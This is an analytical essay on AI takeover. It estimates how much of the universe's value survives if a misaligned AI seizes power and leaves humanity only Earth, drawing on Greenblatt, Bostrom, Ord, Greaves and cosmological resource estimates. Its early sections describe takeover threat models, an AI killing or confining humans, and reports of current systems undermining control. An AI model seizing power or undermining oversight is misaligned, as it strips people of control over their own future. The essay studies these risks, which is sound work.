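# How much of the universe's potential value survives if humanity keeps only Earth and a misaligned AI takes the rest

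## Humanity keeps Earth and an AI takes the rest

Custody is an outcome in which a misaligned AI holds all decisive power and humans survive at its discretion. An AI counts as misaligned if it flagrantly violates its developers' intentions and no other group of people controls it. In the standard version, humans keep Earth and the AI takes the rest of the affectable universe. The affectable universe is everything that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could ever reach, which is about 20 billion galaxies. People on Earth may live long and pleasant lives, but neither they nor their descendants will settle other stars.

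The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this outcome as well as extinction, because it includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. But the definition doesn't specify how much is lost. Depending on the assumptions, the share of humanity's potential value that survives if it keeps only Earth ranges from about one part in 10^30 to most of it.

An AI could reach this position by force or by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems undermine it. It cites evidence that current systems already use their limited ability to undermine control in some situations.

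Control on Earth matters for the rest of the universe because the first settlers may keep what they settle. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, think that an industrial explosion driven by AI could lead to the settlement of other star systems within years or decades. If a star system is easier to defend than to conquer, whoever launches the first wave of the fastest self-copying probes could hold nearly all the resources that will ever be available. If humanity keeps only Earth, the AI launches that wave and decides what happens to the galaxies.

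### Why an AI might spare people

An AI with all the power and no interest in people would probably kill them as a side effect of its industry, which would boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and material. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from this point in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and then works out how much the AI would have to give up to spare them.

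An AI that spares humanity would lose resources mostly through delay. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so the later the AI starts, the fewer galaxies it can reach. Keeping people physically alive, perhaps in shelters, would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment would take more, but Greenblatt estimates the loss at probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads (scanned brains running on computers) might take a trillionth.

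So even a very weak motive to spare humanity would be enough, if the AI has one. It might have picked up some regard for people in training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humanity alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that an AI with a long-term stake in what humans produce has a self-interested reason to preserve them, even when they cannot threaten it. That reason would be strongest in the early years, while human work is still worth something to the AI.

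A weak motive to spare Earth can also fail. The AI may be so impatient that it minds a month's delay now far more than losing the distant galaxies that the delay would put out of reach. Several AIs may be racing each other and unable to agree on a pause. Or the AI may never get around to sparing Earth, as large organisations neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority.

Greenblatt guesses that some small motive exists with a probability of about 85% and falls short about 20% of the time, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it is both present and sufficient. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he puts extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5% for extinction during the takeover itself. His total for literal extinction, given a takeover,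 is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, so the expected toll is about half of everyone now living.

These numbers depend on particular definitions. A takeover means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, excluding cases where they acquire it through deals with humans that they largely honour. Extinction means that the takeover kills every human within 300 years. Uploading people counts as killing them if they would object to it on reflection. Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes", and he later became slightly more pessimistic in the comments on its LessWrong copy, where he gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about human survival for its own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. Still, if his estimates are even roughly right, a takeover would usually leave humans alive in some form of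 AI custody.

### Whether even slight care is likely

Sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources that even a weak motive would be enough, but this doesn't show that the AI would have one. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, so an AI enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would give up very little by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not send that amount to whoever asks. The analogy is only partly convincing, since rich people do give money to causes they find salient, and humanity as a whole might be more salient to an AI than one stranger is to a billionaire.

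A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepted the structure of his argument but rejected its inputs, putting the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter assigned about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the quantum multiverse who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The figure for training was low because the commenter thought developers would have to get a great deal right to make an AI value actual people in a way that survives its becoming vastly more capable. If they had managed that, there would probably have been no takeover.

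The commenter also sketched an AI that might spare people. Suppose it assigns −1 to killing a living human, +10 to whatever humans would do with a star, and +1,000 to what it could do with the star itself. Killing eight billion people would then lose it eight billion units, which is more than the solar system is worth to it but much less than the reachable universe is worth. It would let people live and give them only what they need to survive, so pure custody of this kind requires no generosity with resources.

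Another objection, from the LessWrong discussion, is that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. A billionth of the affectable universe is 20 galaxies, and an AI with a faint preference for living humans may prefer the 20 galaxies. Greenblatt answered that he meant a kind of caring that gives up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He said even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone.

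The main disagreement seems to be over whether AIs would resemble humans in this respect, so the comparison with humans can't settle it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think very few of the ways an AI could care about humans would be good for us. An AI with some attachment to humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them as the most numerous animal. In a companion piece, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

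### Comfortable disempowerment

Vladimir Nesov argues for nearly the opposite forecast in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). He expects humanity to survive, to live as well as its resources allow, and never to get more than a tiny fraction of the universe.

Nesov's argument needs only minimal alignment. Most people would not want a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if they could prevent it with almost no effort and no risk. Training on human writing, together with half-successful efforts at alignment, might leave AIs with about that much regard for humans. Nesov sees little reason for such AIs to treat humans badly. Farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, whereas a technologically mature AI would have no use for humans and so would not harm them by exploiting them. Providing medicine, infrastructure and good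 government would take very few of its resources. But nobody can make more matter, so humans would get little of it. They would hardly notice the loss at first. Later, no human mind could grow to the level of the strongest AIs, because there would be too little matter to run it on. Much later, after the stars had burnt out, humanity's small allotment would run down.

The first comment under the post calls this arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium". Humans die out if the AIs value them slightly less than the alternative uses of the same resources, and get real power and a real share if the AIs value them slightly more. The arrangement would then exist only in a narrow range between these two cases.

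Greenblatt's guesses give some idea of how thin the strip is. He puts 85% on the AI having at least a small motive and 30% on a motive worth more than a thousandth of its resources. That leaves 55% for motives worth between a billionth and a thousandth, a millionfold range. If possible AIs' regard for humans is spread over a range like that, custody is not especially fragile. If AIs tend to care about people either wholeheartedly or not at all, the strip may be nearly empty and the commenter right. Nesov grants that his argument fails without the minimal alignment.

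He also suggests how the regard might last. The first human-level AIs may be wary of building successors they cannot align, and may wait until they can pass on their own values. The same commenter doubted this and expected any real AI to build successors without waiting.

### What humans might be left with

The allotment is the matter, energy and time that the AI leaves to humans. In rising order of size, it might be:

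- Stored or uploaded people. An AI could scan everyone and run the scans on a small computer, or keep them paused. Greenblatt counts a scan that never runs again as a death. Nesov mentions a stingier option, in which the AI keeps genetic data and internet archives and restarts humanity at its convenience. Everyone now alive would die, though humanity would have a future.
- Earth, with its biosphere more or less intact and enough sunlight to keep it so.
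- The solar system, which is one star out of roughly 10^22 in the affectable universe.
- One galaxy, or one part in 20 billion.

An AI that preserves Earth can give up far more than humans receive. At the upper limit of Greenblatt's estimate, it forgoes a billionth of its resources, or 20 galaxies, but humans end up with one planet and the rest is lost to the delay. Once the AI has accepted that delay, it could give humans much more while losing almost nothing extra. Greenblatt estimates that handing over a whole star after a few decades would take far less than 10^-20 of a patient AI's resources, so humans might be able to bargain for more than Earth.

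### Measuring the value of a future

To ask what share of value survives, one needs a sense in which one future can be half as good as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill get this from gambles. They give the value 1 to a best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well for humanity (at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go). They give the value 0 to extinction, where the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Any other future F then has the value p if these two prospects are equally good:

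- F for certain
- the best feasible future with probability p, and extinction with probability 1 − p

A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A safe and happy Earth is worth 0.000001 if it is exactly as good as a one-in-a-million chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

The method assumes that any two prospects can be compared under a given moral view, and that these comparisons are consistent enough to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Some reasonable views don't meet these conditions, so the scale can't be used for them. The method does not assume that only consequences matter morally. Someone can judge that the gamble is the better prospect and also think that nobody has the right to take it with other people's lives.

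The definition doesn't mention resources, and a share of resources may be a very poor guide to a share of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free and wonderfully happy, with Earth restored to a natural paradise. It needs no more than the solar system. In one of their worked examples, this utopia is worth 0.8 on a moral view where value has a low ceiling, and 0.0001 (a placeholder for some tiny number) on a view where value has no ceiling. If value is strictly proportional to resources, even an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way is worth only one 20-billionth of the potential value.

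The value of what humans do with their allotment, on this scale from 0 to 1, is the kept share. It is only one part of what custody is worth, since the AI will be doing something with all those galaxies:

*total value = value of the human allotment + value of what the AI does with the rest*

The first term is the value the future would have if humans used their allotment as they actually do and everything else stayed empty. The second is how much the AI's activities add to or subtract from that value. It is zero if the AI fills the galaxies with lifeless machinery, may be positive if the AI creates minds whose lives go well, and may be negative if it creates minds that suffer. Since the AI holds nearly all the resources, the second term could be much larger than the first, whether positive or negative. Custody could therefore be worse than extinction even if everyone on Earth flourished.

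The second term also applies when the AI spares nobody. A takeover that kills every human has zero value only if nothing of moral value replaces them. So if value adds up across regions of space, and the AI would use the galaxies the same way whether or not it spares humanity, sparing humanity improves the outcome by exactly the share humanity keeps.

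## The astronomical waste argument

The best-known reason to expect the surviving share of value to be tiny comes from Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The stars are already burning, and nearly all of their energy goes to waste. The paper is about delay rather than AI, and in it Bostrom estimated how many worthwhile lives humanity forgoes for each century it puts off settling other stars.

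### What a century of delay costs

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contains about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them at once. A century's delay would then mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than 10 trillion for each second of delay.

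The number is far larger if people can live as digital minds, which run on computers. Bostrom used an estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a planet-sized computer powered by a star, and a typical estimate of 10^17 or fewer for a human brain. That gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 for the supercluster. If each life lasts about a hundred years, humanity forgoes 10^38 lives per century of delay, or roughly 10^29 per second.

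An earlier estimate, based on how fast entropy is increasing, put the loss at 10^46 or more lives per century. Bostrom set it aside because he wanted a lower bound, and this estimate assumes that a civilisation could put all the wasted energy to productive use. No known technology comes close to doing that.

To get from lives to value, Bostrom had to assume that the lives would be worth living. He considered this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least decent conditions. He also needed a moral theory that doesn't give a person's welfare less weight because many other happy people exist or because it comes later. The theory need not be utilitarian, since someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty gets the same result if those goods add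 up across people. The conclusion also holds if part of the good is diversity, which may be harder to increase as the population grows, as long as some other significant part keeps adding up.

Settling the supercluster one second sooner would be worth 10^29 lives, but Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically bring settlement forward by years or decades. If the usable period is at least a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses no more than 1% of it. Reducing the risk of never settling at all by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years.

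The lesson is less clear on person-affecting views, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and no reason to create extra happy people. If nobody now alive will live to use the resources of other stars, extinction would deprive each living person of perhaps 40 years of life on average. That would be a great disaster, but Bostrom put it in the same range as poverty or disease. On the same assumption, custody might deprive present people of almost nothing, because they would live out their lives on Earth either way.

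Bostrom thought it overconfident to rule out that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonization. They might get billions of subjective years and greatly expanded minds. Extra money quickly loses value for someone as rich as Bill Gates, but it isn't clear that extra lifespan and mental power would do the same. If they don't, keeping only Earth could be an astronomical loss even for people alive today.

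### From delay to custody

Under custody, the delay is permanent everywhere except Earth. By Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, 10 billion people on Earth are one part in 10^13 of the population the supercluster could hold. If the supercluster could have been full of digital minds and Earth keeps only biological humans, that share falls to one part in 10^28. The affectable universe is far larger than one supercluster, so Earth's share of it is smaller still.

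Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already applied the term "existential risk" to adverse outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called sudden extinction a "bang", and an outcome in which humanity continues but can never develop much further a "crunch". The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, which summarises his categories, lists an unfriendly AI among the causes of a bang. If the AI leaves people alive on Earth and takes the rest of the universe, the outcome is closer to a crunch.

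The argument that Earth-bound survival is nearly as bad as extinction can be set out as follows:

1. In the best feasible future, humanity uses a large part of the affectable universe, and uses it well.
2. Under custody, humans permanently keep only a minute fraction of those resources. *(Later sections measure the fraction.)*
3. The value that humans bring about is roughly proportional to the resources they use. *(Later sections test this premise most closely.)*
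4. What the AI does with everything else has no moral value, good or bad. *(A later section tests this.)*
5. So custody has only a minute fraction of the value of the best feasible future.
6. Extinction has the value 0.
7. So custody is nearly as bad as extinction.

Premise 3 matters most because premise 2 is only about matter, energy and time. Someone can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still think a flourishing Earth achieves most of what is worth achieving. Bostrom's requirement that value add up across people rules out that view.

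The conclusion is also about proportions. The absolute difference between humanity keeping only Earth and dying out may be enormous, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who would ever have lived on Earth under custody. That difference is small only relative to what the galaxies could have held. Premise 1 also describes the best feasible future rather than the likely one. If humanity would have wasted most of the galaxies anyway, less value is lost when an AI takes them, as discussed in a later section.

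The word "permanently" in premise 2 also needs support. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, describes how an advanced AI could keep its goals fixed for astronomically long periods. The AI could store exact copies of itself in many places and reload an early version to check that nothing had changed. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of the paper, doubted that this would be enough, because the AI would keep meeting new evidence, which could change its concepts and therefore what its original goals amount to. The commenter added that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, which over a long enough time might give humans a way out.

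### Custody as lost potential

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves some minor kinds of flourishing possible, and an outcome that leaves a remote chance of recovery. Ord leaves the threshold vague but says that the greater part of the potential must be gone, with very little left.

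Ord divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Custody seems to belong in this last category, since humans survive and may well keep their civilisation. But it would be an unusual dystopia, because Earth might be free, just and happy, and nearly all of the loss would be elsewhere. Ord's examples include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice and worlds where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. In these, something is wrong with people's lives or with what has replaced them.

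Ord also sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them, as the EA Forum entry on the subject explains. Custody could be any of these, since people might resent the AI for taking the stars or might be content with Earth. Under Ord's definition, an outcome can be an existential catastrophe even if people are content with it. He says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now, merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe, and he compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time but may lose most of what its life could have been.

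By the same reasoning, a civilisation would suffer an existential catastrophe if it chose to live happily on Earth until the Sun died and never went further. Many people would find that conclusion strange. It follows only if the unused galaxies were a large part of humanity's potential, which is premise 3.

Losing control is separate from losing resources. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a book excerpt published in Nautilus, Ord observes that humanity can choose its own future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot. Humans under custody couldn't choose theirs either, even if they were treated much better than chimpanzees are. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could consider this a grave loss, even apart from the lost resources. But this doesn't by itself show that the loss is nearly total.

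### What "potential" means

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines several ways to define humanity's potential precisely. If it is the value of the best future that remains possible, custody might not reduce it at all, because there would always be some chance that the AI relents. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, but she thinks the takeover should clearly count as a catastrophe.

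She prefers to define an existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event qualifies if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggests 90% as the fraction but says that 50% would also be reasonable. With extinction at 0, custody is an existential catastrophe if

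*value of custody < (1 − α) × expected value of the future before the takeover*

where α is the chosen fraction. Suppose the future was worth 0.4 in expectation. Custody would then be an existential catastrophe if it was worth less than 0.04 with the 90% threshold, or less than 0.2 with the 50% threshold. A happy Earth worth 0.0001 falls far below both. A happy Earth worth 0.8, as it might be on a theory where value has a low ceiling, is above both, and it is also better than what people could have expected before the takeover.

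Whether custody is an existential catastrophe depends on the moral theory, on how well things were likely to go otherwise, and on what the AI does. Greaves allows that even a takeover that kills everyone need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI creates large numbers of beings whose lives go well. We can't use the definition of existential catastrophe to show that custody is nearly worthless, because we have to know roughly what custody is worth before we can apply the definition.

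Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark because she assumes it would be enormously bad. She notes that this assumption may not hold on some person-affecting views, or on views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On those views, an outcome "nearly as bad as extinction" may not be very bad.

### Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If humanity keeping only Earth while a misaligned AI takes the rest is an existential catastrophe, then replacing extinction with that outcome has no value under maxipok, because neither is an OK outcome.

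*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against giving this rule exclusive priority. The main defence of the rule is a claim the paper calls Dichotomy: almost all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and nothing we do can give them a value in between. If that were true, the only thing worth doing for the long-term future would be to raise the chance of an extremely good one.

The paper shows how maxipok can go wrong with a hypothetical choice about world government. Terrorists have a 1% chance of using biological weapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of time. Expected value would be 95% of its risk-free level with the government and 99% without it, yet someone following maxipok would still choose the government.

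The paper considers three defences of Dichotomy, and they have very different implications for custody.

One defence is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually get close to the best possible outcome, so a society that can reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. If humanity keeps only Earth, people could also work out exactly what to do with the galaxies and be unable to do it, because the galaxies would belong to the AI. Moral progress among humans would help only if it changed how the AI behaved.

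Another defence is that value has a fairly low ceiling, so most futures in which civilisation survives come close to the best. The paper describes this ceiling as intuitive and states that no future could be so good that one should give up the common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, anyone who agrees must value the utopia at more than 0.001. That is still low, but it is ten billion times larger than one part in 10^13.

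The paper argues that a ceiling on value isn't enough to defend Dichotomy, mainly because there is probably no matching limit on how bad things can get. If futures can be much worse than extinction, they don't fall into two groups. If the defence did work, a happy Earth under the AI's custody would belong in the good group, unless the AI filled the rest of the universe with something terrible. Dichotomy, which is used to support maxipok, would then imply that humanity can lose nearly all its resources without an existential catastrophe.

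The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is perhaps more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. The paper leaves this open. If it is true, most human-run futures may also be close to worthless, but that does little to raise Earth's relative value. If value is proportional to resources, a perfectly run Earth is worth more than a universe run at a thousandth of the best efficiency only if Earth has more than a thousandth of the universe's resources, and it has far less.

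The paper's more general objection to Dichotomy is that groups with different values may divide space between them. If star systems are easy to defend, the division could last indefinitely, and the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on who holds how much. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought division could instead make most futures without extinction about equally good, because if a vast number of groups each took a small piece, their differences would average out. The outcome would then depend mainly on avoiding extinction until space was divided.

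Another commenter thought the paper had picked too strong a version of Dichotomy. A weaker version says that most lock-ins that move civilisation away from the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the value. There could be exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but maxipok might still be a useful rule of thumb, which is all Bostrom said it was.

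### Whether custody lies in between

Custody divides space between two parties, but extremely unequally. If value is proportional to resources and the AI's activities are worth nothing, humanity could achieve up to half the value of the best feasible future with half the galaxies, but almost none of it with one planet. Custody is therefore not a counterexample to Dichotomy on such a theory of value.

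*Beyond Existential Risk* seems to treat it that way. Its examples of existential catastrophe include a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, "as we have done with giant pandas". But the paper assumes the near-zero value as part of the example and doesn't infer it from humans keeping only a small reserve. A defender of a low ceiling would reject that inference.

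Custody could be worth 0.8 on a theory with a low ceiling, which is close to the best outcome, but it may be nearly worthless on a theory of proportional value. Someone who isn't sure which theory is right can still give it an intermediate expected value. With 10% credence in the ceiling and 90% in proportional value, the average is about 0.08, assuming that the 0-to-1 scale means the same thing on both theories. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the similar but more general point that mixing an all-or-nothing distribution of futures with a smoother one gives a distribution that isn't all or nothing. It adds that the result depends on how one compares the stakes between theories, and that there is no agreed way to do this.

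The choice between these views has practical consequences, which the paper's own accounting leaves out. It splits the benefit of an action into two parts:

*benefit = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)*

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after the action. The left-hand part is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part is the benefit from improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs. The formula has no term for making a catastrophe less bad, because it gives every catastrophe a value of 0.

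Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone, and some policy would ensure that the AI spares Earth instead. If custody still counts as an existential catastrophe, neither P nor K changes, so the policy has no value under the formula. Its actual value is 10% of the value of custody. If custody is worth one part in 10^13, the policy is worth one part in 10^14, and ignoring it does no harm. But if custody is worth 0.8, the policy is worth 0.08, which is as much as cutting the chance of a deadly takeover from 10% to 2%, even if every future without a takeover would be the best feasible one.

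## Earth's fraction of the reachable matter, energy and time

Earth receives about 5 × 10^-30 of the starlight in the affectable universe. The lowest estimates of what humanity keeps, around one part in 10^30, come from this fraction. The sunlight reaching Earth is easy to measure, but how long people will keep receiving it depends partly on the AI. The size of the affectable universe depends on how fast ships can travel, whether other civilisations want the same galaxies, and how dark energy behaves in the future.

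### Why only part of the universe is within reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a ship or light ray that leaves Earth today can reach only a limited set of galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates this limit using the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM. In this model, the acceleration comes from dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and keeps the same density as space expands.

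Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between clusters of galaxies have doubled. Light always crosses one light year of space per year. But once space has stretched by a factor of a, that light year covers only 1/a of a light year on a map of the universe as it is now. The total distance that light can still cover on today's map is therefore

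*r = c × ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future*

This total would have no limit if a(t) grew slowly enough. Under ΛCDM, however, a(t) eventually doubles every 12 billion years, so each doubling period adds half as much distance as the one before. If a(t) doubled at that rate from today, the limit would be 17.3 billion light years, which is 12 billion divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion, because space is now expanding slightly faster in proportion to its size than it will later.

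A sphere of that radius around Earth contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and less than 5% of its galaxies are close enough for anything we do now to affect them.

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. The low end looks more plausible, so the Sun is probably closer to one star in 10^21 than one in 10^23. At half a solar mass each, 10^23 stars would weigh 10^53 kg, which is Ord's figure for all the mass and energy in the region, including dark energy. Ordinary matter makes up only about 5% of that total, so even 10^22 stars would outweigh all of it.

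### Shares of power and matter

Ord also compares the power available at each scale, extending a ranking of civilisations by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. Dividing each figure by the last one gives the shares:

| Source | Power (watts) | Share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^-30 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 10^-20 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 10^-9 |
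| The affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 1 |

The figure for Earth assumes that people capture all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, or 3 × 10^-34 of the total, so people confined to Earth could increase their power use more than ten-thousandfold.

People on Earth could not use much more power than that, even if the AI sent them extra, because the planet has to radiate away whatever energy they use. Extra heat equal to 1% of the incoming sunlight would warm it by about 0.7°C. To use much more power, people would have to move their industry off the planet.

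The Milky Way's share depends on whether one counts galaxies or adds up the power they emit as light. It is one of 20 billion galaxies but emits about a billionth of their total power, so it is about 20 times brighter than the average. Most galaxies are faint, and if astronomers find many more faint ones, the Milky Way's share by count will fall but its share of power will hardly change. Power is the better measure here because a civilisation would gain much less from a dwarf galaxy than from the Milky Way.

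Earth does somewhat better by mass. It weighs 6 × 10^24 kg, and the solar system weighs about 2 × 10^30 kg, nearly all of it in the Sun. Their shares depend on what counts as usable:

| What is counted | Total mass | Earth's share | Solar system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass and energy, including dark energy | 10^53 kg | 6 × 10^-29 | 2 × 10^-23 |
| All matter | 3 × 10^52 kg | 2 × 10^-28 | 7 × 10^-23 |
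| Matter that is neither dark matter nor thin gas between galaxies | 6 × 10^50 kg | 10^-26 | 3 × 10^-21 |

The last row leaves out 98% of all matter. Ord notes that nobody knows how to use dark matter, and that the gas between galaxies may be too thin to collect.

Earth's share of the reachable mass is between 12 and 2,000 times its share of the power. But most of Earth's mass is in the mantle and core, which people could not mine on a large scale without wrecking the planet. If people can use only the crust, which is about half a percent of Earth's mass, Earth's share falls to between 3 × 10^-31 and 5 × 10^-29, about the same as its share of power.

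### How travel speed changes the total

These totals assume travel at almost the speed of light. Ships that travel at a constant fraction of that speed can reach the same fraction of the distance, and the volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the distance. At half the speed of light, humanity could have reached an eighth of the affectable universe, or about 2.5 billion galaxies, and at a tenth of the speed of light, a thousandth, or about 20 million.

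Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, get much lower numbers. They imagine launching probes from the solar system to every reachable galaxy at once. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. A fixed launcher accelerates the probe, which carries a rocket only for slowing down. Probes with fission rockets travel at 50% of the speed of light, those with fusion rockets at 80%, and those with antimatter rockets at 99%.

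| Speed | Galaxies by the cube rule | Armstrong and Sandberg's count | Cube rule is higher by | Part due to coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 116 million | 22 times | 6.9 times |
| 80% | 10 billion | 762 million | 13 times | 4.2 times |
| 99% | 19 billion | 4.13 billion | 4.7 times | 1.5 times |

Much of the gap arises because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so its range falls further and further short of the cube rule. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched once at half the speed of light reaches 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years), while one that constantly regains its original speed reaches 2.36 billion. That is 1.9 times the distance and 6.9 times the volume.

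After correcting for coasting, the two sets of numbers still differ by a factor of about three at every speed. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies and use older measurements of the expansion, which put the limit for light at about 15.4 billion light years, so the two sets are consistent. Sandberg finds that stopping to accelerate again once every billion years recovers nearly all of the distance lost to coasting, so the cube rule is the better guide to what humanity could have reached.

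Energy would not have been a serious obstacle. Launching all the 30-gram replicators would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, hence the paper's title. If each replicator weighed 500 tons, as in a very cautious 1980 design, launching them would take between 754 and 11,400 years of that output. Sandberg also considers a civilisation that can convert matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at c × √(1 − f²). An even split gives 87% of the speed of light.

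Slowing down is harder. A fission-powered probe has to weigh 31 tons at launch to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, and 32 million tons to stop it from 80%. High speeds therefore depend on engines that don't exist yet, or on other methods such as braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of little more than a trillionth of a kilogram could also destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg assume that 40 probes are sent to each galaxy.

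Earth's share depends on how fast humanity would have traveled in the best feasible future. At half the speed of light, the share rises by a factor of 8, or about 55 if the probes only coast. At a tenth of the speed of light, it rises by a factor of 1,000, and coasting could multiply that by up to 8. Slow travel could therefore raise Earth's share by three or four orders of magnitude, from about 10^-30 to 10^-26. Ships slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light might never escape the Milky Way, in which case Earth would have 5 × 10^-21 of what humanity could have used.

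### What delay costs

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year, so its volume shrinks each year by three parts in 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. This comes to about three galaxies a year. Ord's figures for longer delays leave these shares of the galaxies within reach:

| Delay before setting out | Share still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
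| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

At this rate, a delay of about five years would lose the AI a billionth of its resources, which is Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving Earth's environment. A patient AI might delay its launch much longer anyway, because a faster ship can overtake one that left earlier. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait.

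The table also shows that if the AI released humanity after a million years, 99.98% of the galaxies would still be physically within reach, so expansion isn't what makes the loss under custody permanent. But by then the AI's probes would have been travelling for a million years. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take resources from a settler who can convert matter into energy, since the settler can burn everything rather than surrender it. If so, people would get galaxies only if the AI handed them over, however early it released them.

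### How long Earth can last

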